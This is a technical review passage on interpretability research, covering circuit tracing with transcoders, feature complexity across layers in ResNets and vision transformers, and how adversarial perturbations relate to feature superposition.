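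In 2025 Anthropic used this method to study how one of its language models answered a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced California's capital.

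Yang and colleagues extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that takes images and text. They gave it a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Features for planets led to more specific features and finally to one that combined the word "Mars" with the planet's appearance. When they suppressed the visual Mars features and activated Earth ones, the later features and the model's answer both switched from Mars to Earth. The graph also contained features for space shuttles, although the picture showed none, which suggests the model had learned to associate planets with spacecraft.

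The most useful example from Yang and colleagues is a wrong answer from Gemma, which gave five as the number of fingers on a six-fingered hand. In the graph, visual features for a hand led to features for the number five and then to the answer. The researchers found no feature for six, although they had found one for groups of three objects in another image. The answer seems to have come from what hands usually look like instead of from counting. The graph doesn't show whether the image-processing part of the model failed to detect the extra finger or whether later layers didn't use that information.

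Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked how image models recognise things with no visible form, such as anger. They traced circuits in DINOv2 and a version of CLIP using simple icons, like a face with flames for "angry". Colours and shapes were the largest group of features throughout CLIP, but objects and abstract ideas made up a growing share in later layers. An icon's circuit might therefore lead from reddish colours to fire to anger.

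To test the circuits in CLIP, Ding and colleagues added noise to the most influential features, which together accounted for half of the total influence. This made the correct answer about seven times less likely, while the same noise on randomly chosen features had a tiny effect. People also judged 300 strong links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept. Where most judges agreed, they found a specific relation in 75% of the links, compared with 23% of deliberately mismatched pairs. This supports the general pattern, though not for every strong link.

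### How closely the replacements match

A circuit made of transcoder features explains the original network only as far as the transcoders reproduce it. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested how well transcoders reproduce two versions of CLIP with different image patch sizes. Their cross-layer transcoders typically explained 89% to 95% of the variation in the blocks' outputs.

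Even at that level, errors can build up when transcoders replace several of a vision transformer's many successive blocks, because each transcoder receives the errors of those before it. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured this effect on a 100-category version of ImageNet, using the model with larger patches, which has 12 blocks. The model also has a summary position, which collects information from the patches and supplies the final representation.

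| Blocks replaced | Positions | Accuracy, ordinary transcoders | Accuracy, cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | All | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | All | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | All | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | All | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| All 12 | Summary only | 80.5% | 80.9% |

The late blocks are easy to replace, but errors from replacing the early ones add up. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the original blocks still process all the patches. The advantage of cross-layer transcoders over ordinary ones is that they show how much each earlier block contributes to a later output, though they are not clearly more accurate.

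Chatzoudis and colleagues kept only the four largest of these contributions in the final block for each image. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories stayed at about 80.5%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, it fell from 61.3% to 60.0%. Removing just the largest contribution lowered ImageNet accuracy to 74.9%.

Replacement worked better in the version with smaller patches. Replacing all 12 blocks at every position lowered that version's accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1% with the best of three ways of enforcing sparsity, and to 70.8% with the worst.

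Ding and colleagues report a closer match on their icons. Their transcoders explained 92% of the variation in CLIP's block outputs and 98% in DINOv2's. Replacing all 12 blocks of CLIP with transcoders lowered its accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but changed its top answer for 9.8% of the images.

Their transcoders were also much less sparse, allowing 1,024 active features at each position to predict an output of only 768 numbers. Chatzoudis and colleagues allowed 128 in most of their tests. Having more active features makes it easier to match the output closely but leaves more to interpret. The two groups also used different CLIP models and images, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

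Yang and colleagues allowed only 48 active features in each block of Gemma. They plotted the unexplained variation for each layer, which was lower when the training data included images as well as text, but didn't measure how often the replacement gave the original model's answer. Their graphs do include the remaining error as separate nodes:

error = original block's output − transcoder's output

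A large contribution from an error node warns that the named features leave out something important. The node doesn't show what is missing.

Even a perfect match on familiar images wouldn't prove that the replacement works the same way as the original. Suppose nearly every training image with a sheep also contains grass. A transcoder could predict the block's sheep signal from a grass feature, although the original block detects wool. Their outputs would match for a sheep in a field but not for one on a beach. Changing features in the original network helps to detect such differences, but Yang and colleagues intervened on the replacement model. The change from Mars to Earth is therefore direct evidence about the transcoders but only indirect evidence about Gemma.

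### Naming the features

How people interpret a circuit also depends on the labels they give its features. The usual method is to find the images that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. But if a feature's strongest images all show dogs and it also fires at half strength on shaggy rugs, the label "dog" is too narrow. Gorton avoided this problem by sampling images from ten levels of activation, from the weakest to the strongest.

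Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify a related problem with choosing every image above a fixed threshold. Strong activations are rare, so most of the selected images lie just above the threshold, and a small change to it can replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues instead generate new images in proportion to

p(x) × exp(β s(x))

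where p(x) is how likely an image is to occur naturally, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β controls how strongly the feature influences the result. At β = 0, this gives ordinary images. Raising β gradually favours images that activate the feature, without a sharp cut-off.

Four people rated the clarity of images generated for 100 features of DINOv3, an image model, without knowing which method had produced them. The new method scored 2.9 out of 4, and two other image-generation methods scored about 1.9. The raters didn't judge ordinary top-activating photographs, and a clear concept isn't necessarily the correct one, so the study doesn't show that existing labels are wrong.

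Automatic labels can hide the fact that a feature is still polysemantic. Ding and colleagues used a language model to list the things visible in each icon, then labelled features by how well their activations correlated with those things. For any one icon, they allowed only labels for things present in it. A feature for both "red" and "circle" would get the label "red" on an icon without circles. This restriction makes each circuit easier to read, but the label doesn't show that the feature also responds to circles.

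### From one example to the whole network

An attribution graph explains one answer. To explain a network in general, researchers would need to read the connections between features directly from the weights, as the Circuits team did for curves. Superposition makes this difficult even when the features are clean.

The transcoders that Ding and colleagues trained have 49,152 features in each layer, but their directions lie in a space of only 768 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, so almost every feature in one layer has some connection to almost every feature in the next. That makes about 2.4 billion connections, many of which may exist only because so many directions share so few dimensions.

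For a single image, most of these connections don't matter because most features are inactive. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give this as their main reason for studying attribution graphs. They consider the accidental connections a central obstacle to explaining models more broadly. Someone looking only at the weights could not tell whether the network had learned a small connection from "fire" to "angry" or whether the connection was a side effect of superposition.

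## Where deep networks depart from a simple-to-complex order

In any deep network, later features depend on earlier computation. A circuit that leads from reddish colours to fire to anger fits the familiar picture in which each layer also holds more complex features than the last. That picture is most plausible for networks like VGG16, where each layer receives input only from the layer directly below. Residual connections, which most newer networks have, and attention, which many use, both make it doubtful that a feature's layer indicates its complexity.

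### How residual connections carry early detections upward

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F(h_l)

A residual block adds its input to F, the block's own calculation, which is typically two or three convolutions. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this connection to solve a training problem. A plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and letting the extra ones pass their input along unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find that solution. A residual block passes its input along unchanged if F outputs zero, and adding residual connections reduced the 34-layer network's error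 to 25.0%.

The effect on the hierarchy becomes clear from applying the formula repeatedly, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*:

h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

In a residual network, the input to a late block includes the activations of an early block as one term in a sum. If an early block gives "green" a value of 0.9 at some position, and no later block adds anything in that direction, a block near the top can read the 0.9 directly. In VGG16, every layer in between would have to use some of its weights to copy the value.

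In a residual network, a late layer receives the exact sum of the input and the earlier blocks' outputs only if nothing else changes the activations along the way. The original ResNets apply ReLU after each addition, and in the ImageNet versions the skip connection itself changes the activations at about three places, where the feature maps change size. Later blocks can also cancel what earlier ones added. So residual connections make early detections available to late layers, but training determines which ones remain.

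In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested how much the blocks of a residual network rely on one another. A signal can go through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n routes from input to output. They deleted single layers or blocks from networks trained to classify CIFAR-10. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one of a residual network's 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that shrink the feature maps. The error rose gradually as they swapped more blocks at random, even though the swaps put some late calculations before early ones.

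If every block needed exactly the features that the previous block had just computed, these changes should have ruined the network's accuracy. But the experiment doesn't show that the network is effectively shallow, because deleting one block leaves half of the routes intact, and the error rose as Veit and colleagues removed more blocks. Several blocks may also contribute to the same feature, in which case the network could lose any one of them without much harm.

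### Simple and complex features in the same layer

To test directly whether features develop from simple to complex across layers, researchers need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on someone's impression of a picture. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) proposed one based on how early in the network a linear probe can decode a feature.

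They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and took 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, which has 2,048 neurons. Each feature is a direction in a dictionary, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, though Fel and colleagues used a different method that allows only positive directions and activations. Rebuilding the layer from the dictionary preserved over 99% of the network's predictions. For each feature z, they then trained linear probes on the activations of earlier layers to predict z's value. The complexity score is

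K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_l I_l(z)

where n is the number of layers tested and I_l(z) measures how easily a linear probe can read z from layer l. For a feature scaled to have a variance of 1, I_l is the share of the feature's variation that the probe explains, usually written R². Two invented features over four layers show how the score works:

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | Complexity |
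|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green area | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both features are readable in layer 4, but the first was already available near the pixels.

Fel and colleagues found the whole range of feature complexity in the penultimate layer. To look through so many features, they grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30. Simple features included lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks, and colours such as those of grass and sky. Features for people and for low-quality images were of intermediate complexity, and complex features included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. The layer just before the output therefore detects both colours and animal parts, whereas in a strict simple-to-complex order it would detect only complex features.

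Curve features appear near the top of ResNet-50, which is surprising because InceptionV1 has curve detectors in its fifth layer. This may be because the ResNet-50 features respond to something more specific than a short arc, but the study doesn't settle this.

#### Where the features form

Fel and colleagues next asked how features reach the penultimate layer. At every block, they compared the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features with both the running total of activations that the residual connection carries and the new output that the block adds. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which can compare any two sets of activations. For each set, CKA makes a table of how similar every pair of images is. It then centres the two tables and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is near 1 if the same pairs of images are similar in both sets.

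For simple features, the running total contained nearly all the information after the third block, and later blocks changed it little. Complex features formed gradually as each block added to the total. The residual formula would lead one to expect this pattern, but the evidence is based only on similarity, because Fel and colleagues didn't cut the connections to see whether the simple features disappeared.

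Complex features also tended to appear later in training. Fel and colleagues scored when each final feature became readable from the penultimate layer during the 90 passes through the data, and this score had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with complexity. Complexity therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing, and many features don't follow the trend.

#### Which features matter to the answer

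The last step of a ResNet-50 is linear, so a feature's influence on a class score is easy to calculate. If z is the feature's activation and w is its weight on that score, its importance is the average size of w × z over many images. After the first pass through the data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, complex features were generally less important than simple ones. This preference for simple features may encourage the network to rely on spurious cues.

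This kind of average favours common features. Suppose a grass feature adds 1 to a class score and is present in half of all images, while a whisker feature adds 2 but is present in only 5%. Their importance scores are 0.5 and 0.1, although the whisker feature has twice the effect when present. Complex features also matter more together than separately. When Fel and colleagues gradually removed them, starting with the most complex, accuracy fell noticeably.

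Fel and colleagues' most unexpected result was that the average complexity of the top 1% of features by importance fell during training, while the average across all features rose quickly and then levelled off. Important features became readable at earlier layers, which they compare to sediment settling. However, they extracted a new dictionary of features after each pass through the data, so the top 1% late in training may include different features from the top 1% early on. The falling average therefore doesn't prove that any particular feature moved to an earlier layer.

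#### What the score can miss

All these results come from a single ResNet-50, and they depend on linear decoding. Suppose the first three layers contain two independent detections, each present half the time, and the feature is "exactly one of them is present". A linear probe explains none of this feature's variation, although a couple of ReLU neurons could compute it. If the fourth layer computes it, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, higher than the whiskers' score in the table. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the score can overestimate complexity in this way, and that early in training some features clearly could have been represented more simply than they were.

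The study also started from features that were still present at the end, so its dictionary would miss any feature that the network computes halfway up, uses and then discards. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) suggests that this happens in vision transformers. It reports that linear probes read object boundaries best at layer 5 and distance from the camera best at layer 8, and that they read both less well by layer 12.

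### Attention and the receptive field

In a convolutional network, small filters force early features to be local. A 3 × 3 convolution on the pixels cannot compare the left and right wheels of a car, whatever its weights. Vision transformers remove this restriction. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that a transformer applied to image patches, without convolutional layers, could match the best convolutional networks after training on large amounts of data.

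Attention combines the patches. For each patch i, it computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, which are three different weighted combinations of the patch's activations. The output for patch i is then a weighted average of the values of all the patches:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = softmax_j( q_i · k_j / √d )

where d is the length of each query. If patch i has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three patches, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of its output comes from the first patch. The distance between the patches doesn't appear in the formula, although the network can learn to use it because each patch's activations also encode its position. A 224-pixel-wide image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and any of them can draw on all the others from the first layer. In VGG16, receptive fields cover nearly the whole image only after the last pooling.

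A first-layer attention feature can have a wide receptive field and still be simple. It can combine blue at the top of an image with green at the bottom, but it can't combine two wheel detections, because no earlier layer has detected wheels. In a convolutional network, the area a feature covers grows with the number of computation steps behind it, while attention lets the two vary separately.

### Comparing transformers with convolutional networks

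Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, examined how far across an image trained transformers combine information at different layers. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each with its own weights. In the lowest layers, some heads mostly combined nearby patches, while others combined patches from across the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads combined patches from across the image.

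Large transformers needed a lot of training data to learn the local heads. They learned them from JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, but not from ImageNet alone, and the models trained only on ImageNet also classified images much less accurately. Local processing in the early layers therefore seems to be useful for images even when the architecture doesn't impose it. Of all the heads, the local ones had activations most similar to those in the lower layers of a ResNet.

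Raghu and colleagues then compared whole layers using CKA. Low and high layers were quite different in ResNets but much more alike in transformers. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the top third of the transformer had no close counterpart in the ResNet. Residual connections were a major reason for the transformers' uniformity. In transformers trained without residual connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%.

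CKA gives one number for a pair of layers, so it cannot show which features they share. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) examined the features directly by automatically labelling the neurons of four vision transformers and a ResNet-50. The method used CLIP to choose, from 20,000 common English words, the one that best matched the images that activated each neuron most strongly. Colours dominated the first layer, where 19 neurons in one transformer were labelled "green". Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals in the late ones. ResNet-50 followed the same order, with more textures in its middle layers.

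*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a similar trend from about 6,600 hand-labelled sparse-autoencoder features. Even with attention available, one early feature detected L-shaped corners only when the corner lay within a single patch. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some of their features detected things like the narrow space between two objects. *Contravariance Theory*, which reviews comparisons of this kind, also finds that a broad correspondence between early, middle and late layers holds despite the differences between the architectures.

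These results seem to conflict with those of Fel and colleagues, who found colour features in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, because here colour labels almost vanish by the last layer. However, the two studies measured different things. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled single neurons and kept only those whose label fitted better than average for the layer, about 40% of the total in the transformers, so a colour spread over many neurons would not show up. They also describe labelling the final layer inside each block, whose output is only what the block adds to the running total, so their count would miss a colour detection that a residual connection had carried up from below. New features do tend to become more complex with depth, then, but the old ones can remain available.

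### How much of the depth is repetition?

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, found that many neighbouring layers do nearly the same work, whereas a strict simple-to-complex order would require each layer to do a new kind of work. They divided DINOv2's 12 blocks into a few consecutive phases and trained one replacement block for each phase, applied repeatedly. The replacements had to reproduce the activations of every layer, not just the last. With linear classifiers on top, DINOv2 scored 84.5% on ImageNet, three repeated blocks scored 83.0% and two scored 81.2%.

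The order of the phases still mattered, because the model collapsed when layers were swapped between phases, though swapping them within a phase preserved accuracy. The reuse was also less than complete, since each repeated block received a signal indicating which layer it was imitating. The three-block version was further behind at labelling every pixel of a scene, scoring 43.0 against 47.5. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that this approach still needs several distinct blocks and leaves open whether one would be enough.

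Language models show some of the same repetition. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later layers' calculations, but it did affect the next-word prediction. These layers seem mainly to refine an answer already taking shape. The model did not use more of its depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. When the researchers compared a shallow model with a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same work over more layers.

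This doesn't contradict the circuit that led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because a model can combine two facts in its earlier layers and use the rest for refinement. Csordás and colleagues did not find that models build longer chains of steps across their layers for more complex problems. Most of their main measurements used only ten mathematics problems, and they describe the evidence on two-step questions as less clear than that on arithmetic.

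Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a vision transformer from scratch with a single block applied 12 times. It reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary transformer with 12 separate blocks and about ten times as many weights. The result depends on width. With 384 activations per patch instead of 768, the single-block version fell to 68.1%, while the ordinary one still reached 78.2%.

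The repeated block went through distinct stages even though its weights never changed. Its best attention head located the object most accurately around the middle of the 12 steps, then became less accurate while classification continued to improve. Byra and colleagues also made feature visualisations for three neurons at different steps. For the same neuron, these showed simple repeating textures at early steps and more structured patterns later. Three neurons are only an illustration, but since each neuron's weights were identical at every step, the difference had to come from the activations that earlier steps had produced.

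Deep networks are still hierarchical in the sense that later features depend on earlier computation, and more computation makes more complex features possible. But the features in a late layer need not all be complex, and each layer's features need not be more complex than those of the layer before.

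## How small input changes grow through the layers

When later features depend on earlier ones, even a small error near the pixels can affect every feature built on it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues changed photographs by amounts that people could hardly see, and AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their published examples an ostrich.

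The direction of an input change matters more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, made handwritten digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Changes computed to fool a particular network had an average size of only 0.06 but reduced its accuracy to zero.

### A ceiling on growth

Szegedy and colleagues also worked out a limit on how much a network can amplify a change:

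‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L_1 × L_2 × … × L_K × ‖r‖

Here φ(x) is the output of K layers for the image x, r is the change to the image, and double bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. L_k is the maximum gain of layer k, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change. This limit depends only on the weights, because neither ReLU nor max pooling lengthens a change. If each layer has a maximum gain of 1.5, ten layers can multiply a change by at most 1.5^10, or about 58.

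A low ceiling on this growth would guarantee that no small change could alter the label, but AlexNet's ceiling is far too high. The limits for its eight layers of weights range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, even without the normalisation steps. If the top label leads by 10 points, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.00001, while the smallest possible change to one colour value in an ordinary image file is 0.004.

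A high ceiling on the network's gain doesn't mean that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues emphasise. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies one activation by 1.5 and another by 0.5, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a maximum gain of 1.5, so the ceiling is 2.25. But each activation is multiplied once by 1.5 and once by 0.5, so every change shrinks to 0.75 of its size. The network can reach the ceiling only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most. ReLU lowers the real gain further, since a neuron that stays at zero passes no change on.

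The ceiling also doesn't account for the size of the scores. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the ceiling, but it also doubles every score, so the same input changes still cause misclassifications.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) suggests getting tighter limits by calculating the gain of several layers together instead of multiplying their separate maximums. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) calculated limits that apply only near a given image, where they could keep track of the neurons that stay at zero. Their method works on networks as large as AlexNet and VGG16 and gives lower limits than the global calculation. These limits don't show which features an attack uses.

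### Growth by interference

Interference between overlapping features offers one explanation. If an attacker changes feature i by δ_i, and its overlap with the target feature is o_i, the target's value before the ReLU changes by

δ_target + Σ_i o_i δ_i

Suppose the target overlaps 100 other features by 0.1 each, some positively and some negatively, and the attacker may change every feature by up to 0.1. The attacker raises the features with positive overlaps and lowers the others, so that every change pushes the target in the same direction. The target moves by 0.1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.1, compared with 0.1 if there were no overlaps.

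If the signs of the changes were random, most contributions would cancel, and the target would typically move by about 0.14. This is one way a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a small, well-chosen change.

The result depends heavily on how the attacker is limited. Changing 101 features by 0.1 each gives a total Euclidean length of about 1, ten times the length of changing the target alone. If the total length is limited to 0.1, the best attack changes the target by 0.071 and each of the others by 0.007. The target then moves by 0.141, a gain of √(1 + 100 × 0.1²) = 1.41 instead of 11. Researchers use both kinds of limit, so figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

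The example also lets the attacker change each feature separately, which is possible in toy models, where the inputs are the features. With a photograph, the attacker controls only the pixels, and changing one pixel alters many features at once.

### From false detections to false inputs

If the target in this example is a wheel feature with a bias of −0.3, random noise that moves it by 0.14 has no effect. The attack moves it by 1.1, which leaves 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 after the bias, so the next layer receives a wheel detection of 0.8 where there is no wheel.

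Suppose the same attack also produces a false window detection of 0.8. A car neuron with a weight of 1 on each false detection and a bias of −1.5 then outputs 0.1. If both false detections were 0.7, it would output 0. A threshold can therefore stop an error or pass it on. It can also create an error by removing a real detection, as when blur reduced the corner detector's output to 0.

False detections can also cause more interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that an attack can exploit overlaps again at every layer, using the features it has already disturbed. In the example, the next layer's inputs are off by 0.8 instead of 0.1. But the growth doesn't simply multiply from layer to layer, because the same pixel changes have to work for every target, and a change that raises one feature may lower another.

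Gorton and Lewis looked for this growth in ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. They used sparse autoencoders to count the active features for 100,000 images before and after two attacks. One attack takes a single step along the gradient of the loss, and the other takes many small steps.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
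| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The many-step attack activated 12% more features than clean images at the first convolution and 179% more in the last stage. The disturbance clearly grew through the layers, but the counts don't show that interference was the cause. The attack targets the final output, so any successful method should cause its largest changes near the top. A sparse autoencoder may also need more features to describe unusual activations, whatever produced them.

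### Does superposition cause vulnerability?

The better evidence comes from toy models, where researchers can control superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as superposition formed, the models of Elhage and colleagues became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment to models that store 100 features in 20 neurons. They made the features rarer to increase superposition, then measured how much an attack could damage the reconstruction. When they calculated attacks from the known directions, vulnerability rose with superposition (a correlation of about 0.99). With ordinary gradient attacks, vulnerability also rose, but it dipped when the features formed opposite pairs.

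They then reversed the experiment with adversarial training, which trains a network to give correct answers on attacked inputs. This made the toy models less vulnerable and reduced their superposition. On average, features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary model as in an adversarially trained one.

For photographs, Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active features and found that reconstruction errors were lower for more robust networks. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. However, robust networks may have simpler activations, which would be easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

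#### A different count of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with a different measure. They also start from a sparse autoencoder, but calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation over many images. The effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ_i p_i ln p_i )

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as 2.6. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known values.

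Bereska and colleagues reasoned that if superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. They tested this on networks of many sizes, using handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the effective number of features by up to 100% when there were only two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, and narrow ones to lose them.

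Both effects occurred within a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose early layers lost up to half of their effective features while its late layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the gain in the late layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and have to drop some when they don't. Several patterns don't fully fit this explanation. In three-class tasks, for instance, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

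#### Attacks that follow the overlaps

A third study, first released in October 2025, examined the attacks themselves. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the last layer of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. In a simple linear network, the most efficient attack from class j to class k changes the inputs in proportion to

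W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e holds the weights that turn inputs into activations, and w_j and w_k are the two class directions.

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores class 1 as (1, 0), class 2 as (0, 1) and class 3 as (0.7, 0.7). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3, because (0.7, 0.7) is at right angles to (−1, 1). If class 3 is (0.7, −0.7) instead, the same attack reduces the evidence for class 3 by more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Such differences may explain why vulnerability in Gorton and Lewis's models did not depend only on the amount of superposition.

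In the toy networks, gradient attacks matched the predicted direction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements. Transferred attacks succeeded 98% of the time when patterns in the training data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free. When the layer had one neuron for each class, the directions settled at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempts to fool the network failed.

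The results for real images are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and squeezed the activations through a narrow layer before the final scores. When that layer had two neurons for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. With ten neurons, the correlation fell to 0.16.

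Even with the wider layer, an attack that changed each colour value by at most 2/255 lowered the transformer's accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%. With two neurons, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 11.5%. So overlap between class directions helps determine the form of an attack, but removing most of that overlap left the transformer nearly as vulnerable. Overlaps in earlier layers could still be responsible, or there could be another cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

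#### Can the results be reconciled?

| Study | Measure | Networks and data | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis, toy models | Total squared weight per neuron | 100 features in 20 neurons | Superposition fell |
| Gorton and Lewis, photographs | Sparse-autoencoder error | ResNet18 on ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Error fell |
| Bereska and colleagues | Effective number of features per neuron | Small networks and ResNet-18, 2 to 10 classes | Rose or fell, depending on task and width |
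| Stevinson and colleagues | Overlap of class directions | Toy networks and image classifiers with a narrow last layer | Not tested |

Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet photographs, which are much harder to classify than the data in any of Bereska and colleagues' tasks. With 1,000 classes, ResNet18 probably has little spare capacity, and in that case Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to remove features. If so, the two studies' results are consistent for ImageNet, and the increases occur only in easier tasks.

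A layer's effective number of features can also rise while interference stays the same or falls, because a layer with spare neurons can add features without making any of them overlap. The added features could even be easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct. Measuring both interference and the effective number of features in the same networks, on tasks of increasing difficulty, would settle much of this. Until someone does, the increases found by Bereska and colleagues count against the idea that robustness always requires fewer features, but not against interference as a cause of vulnerability. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples support the link between interference and vulnerability, but that how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks remains unresolved.

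### Features that are useful but fragile

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper answers an earlier one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. With the label y coded as +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

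average of ( min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps separate the classes, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. For example, suppose a "shape" feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint pattern in the fur averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features separate the classes equally well, and the most accurate classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. An average cat scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. An attacker can cancel this score by lowering the faint pattern by 0.2, but would have to lower the shape feature by 2 to get the same effect.

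In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
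|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

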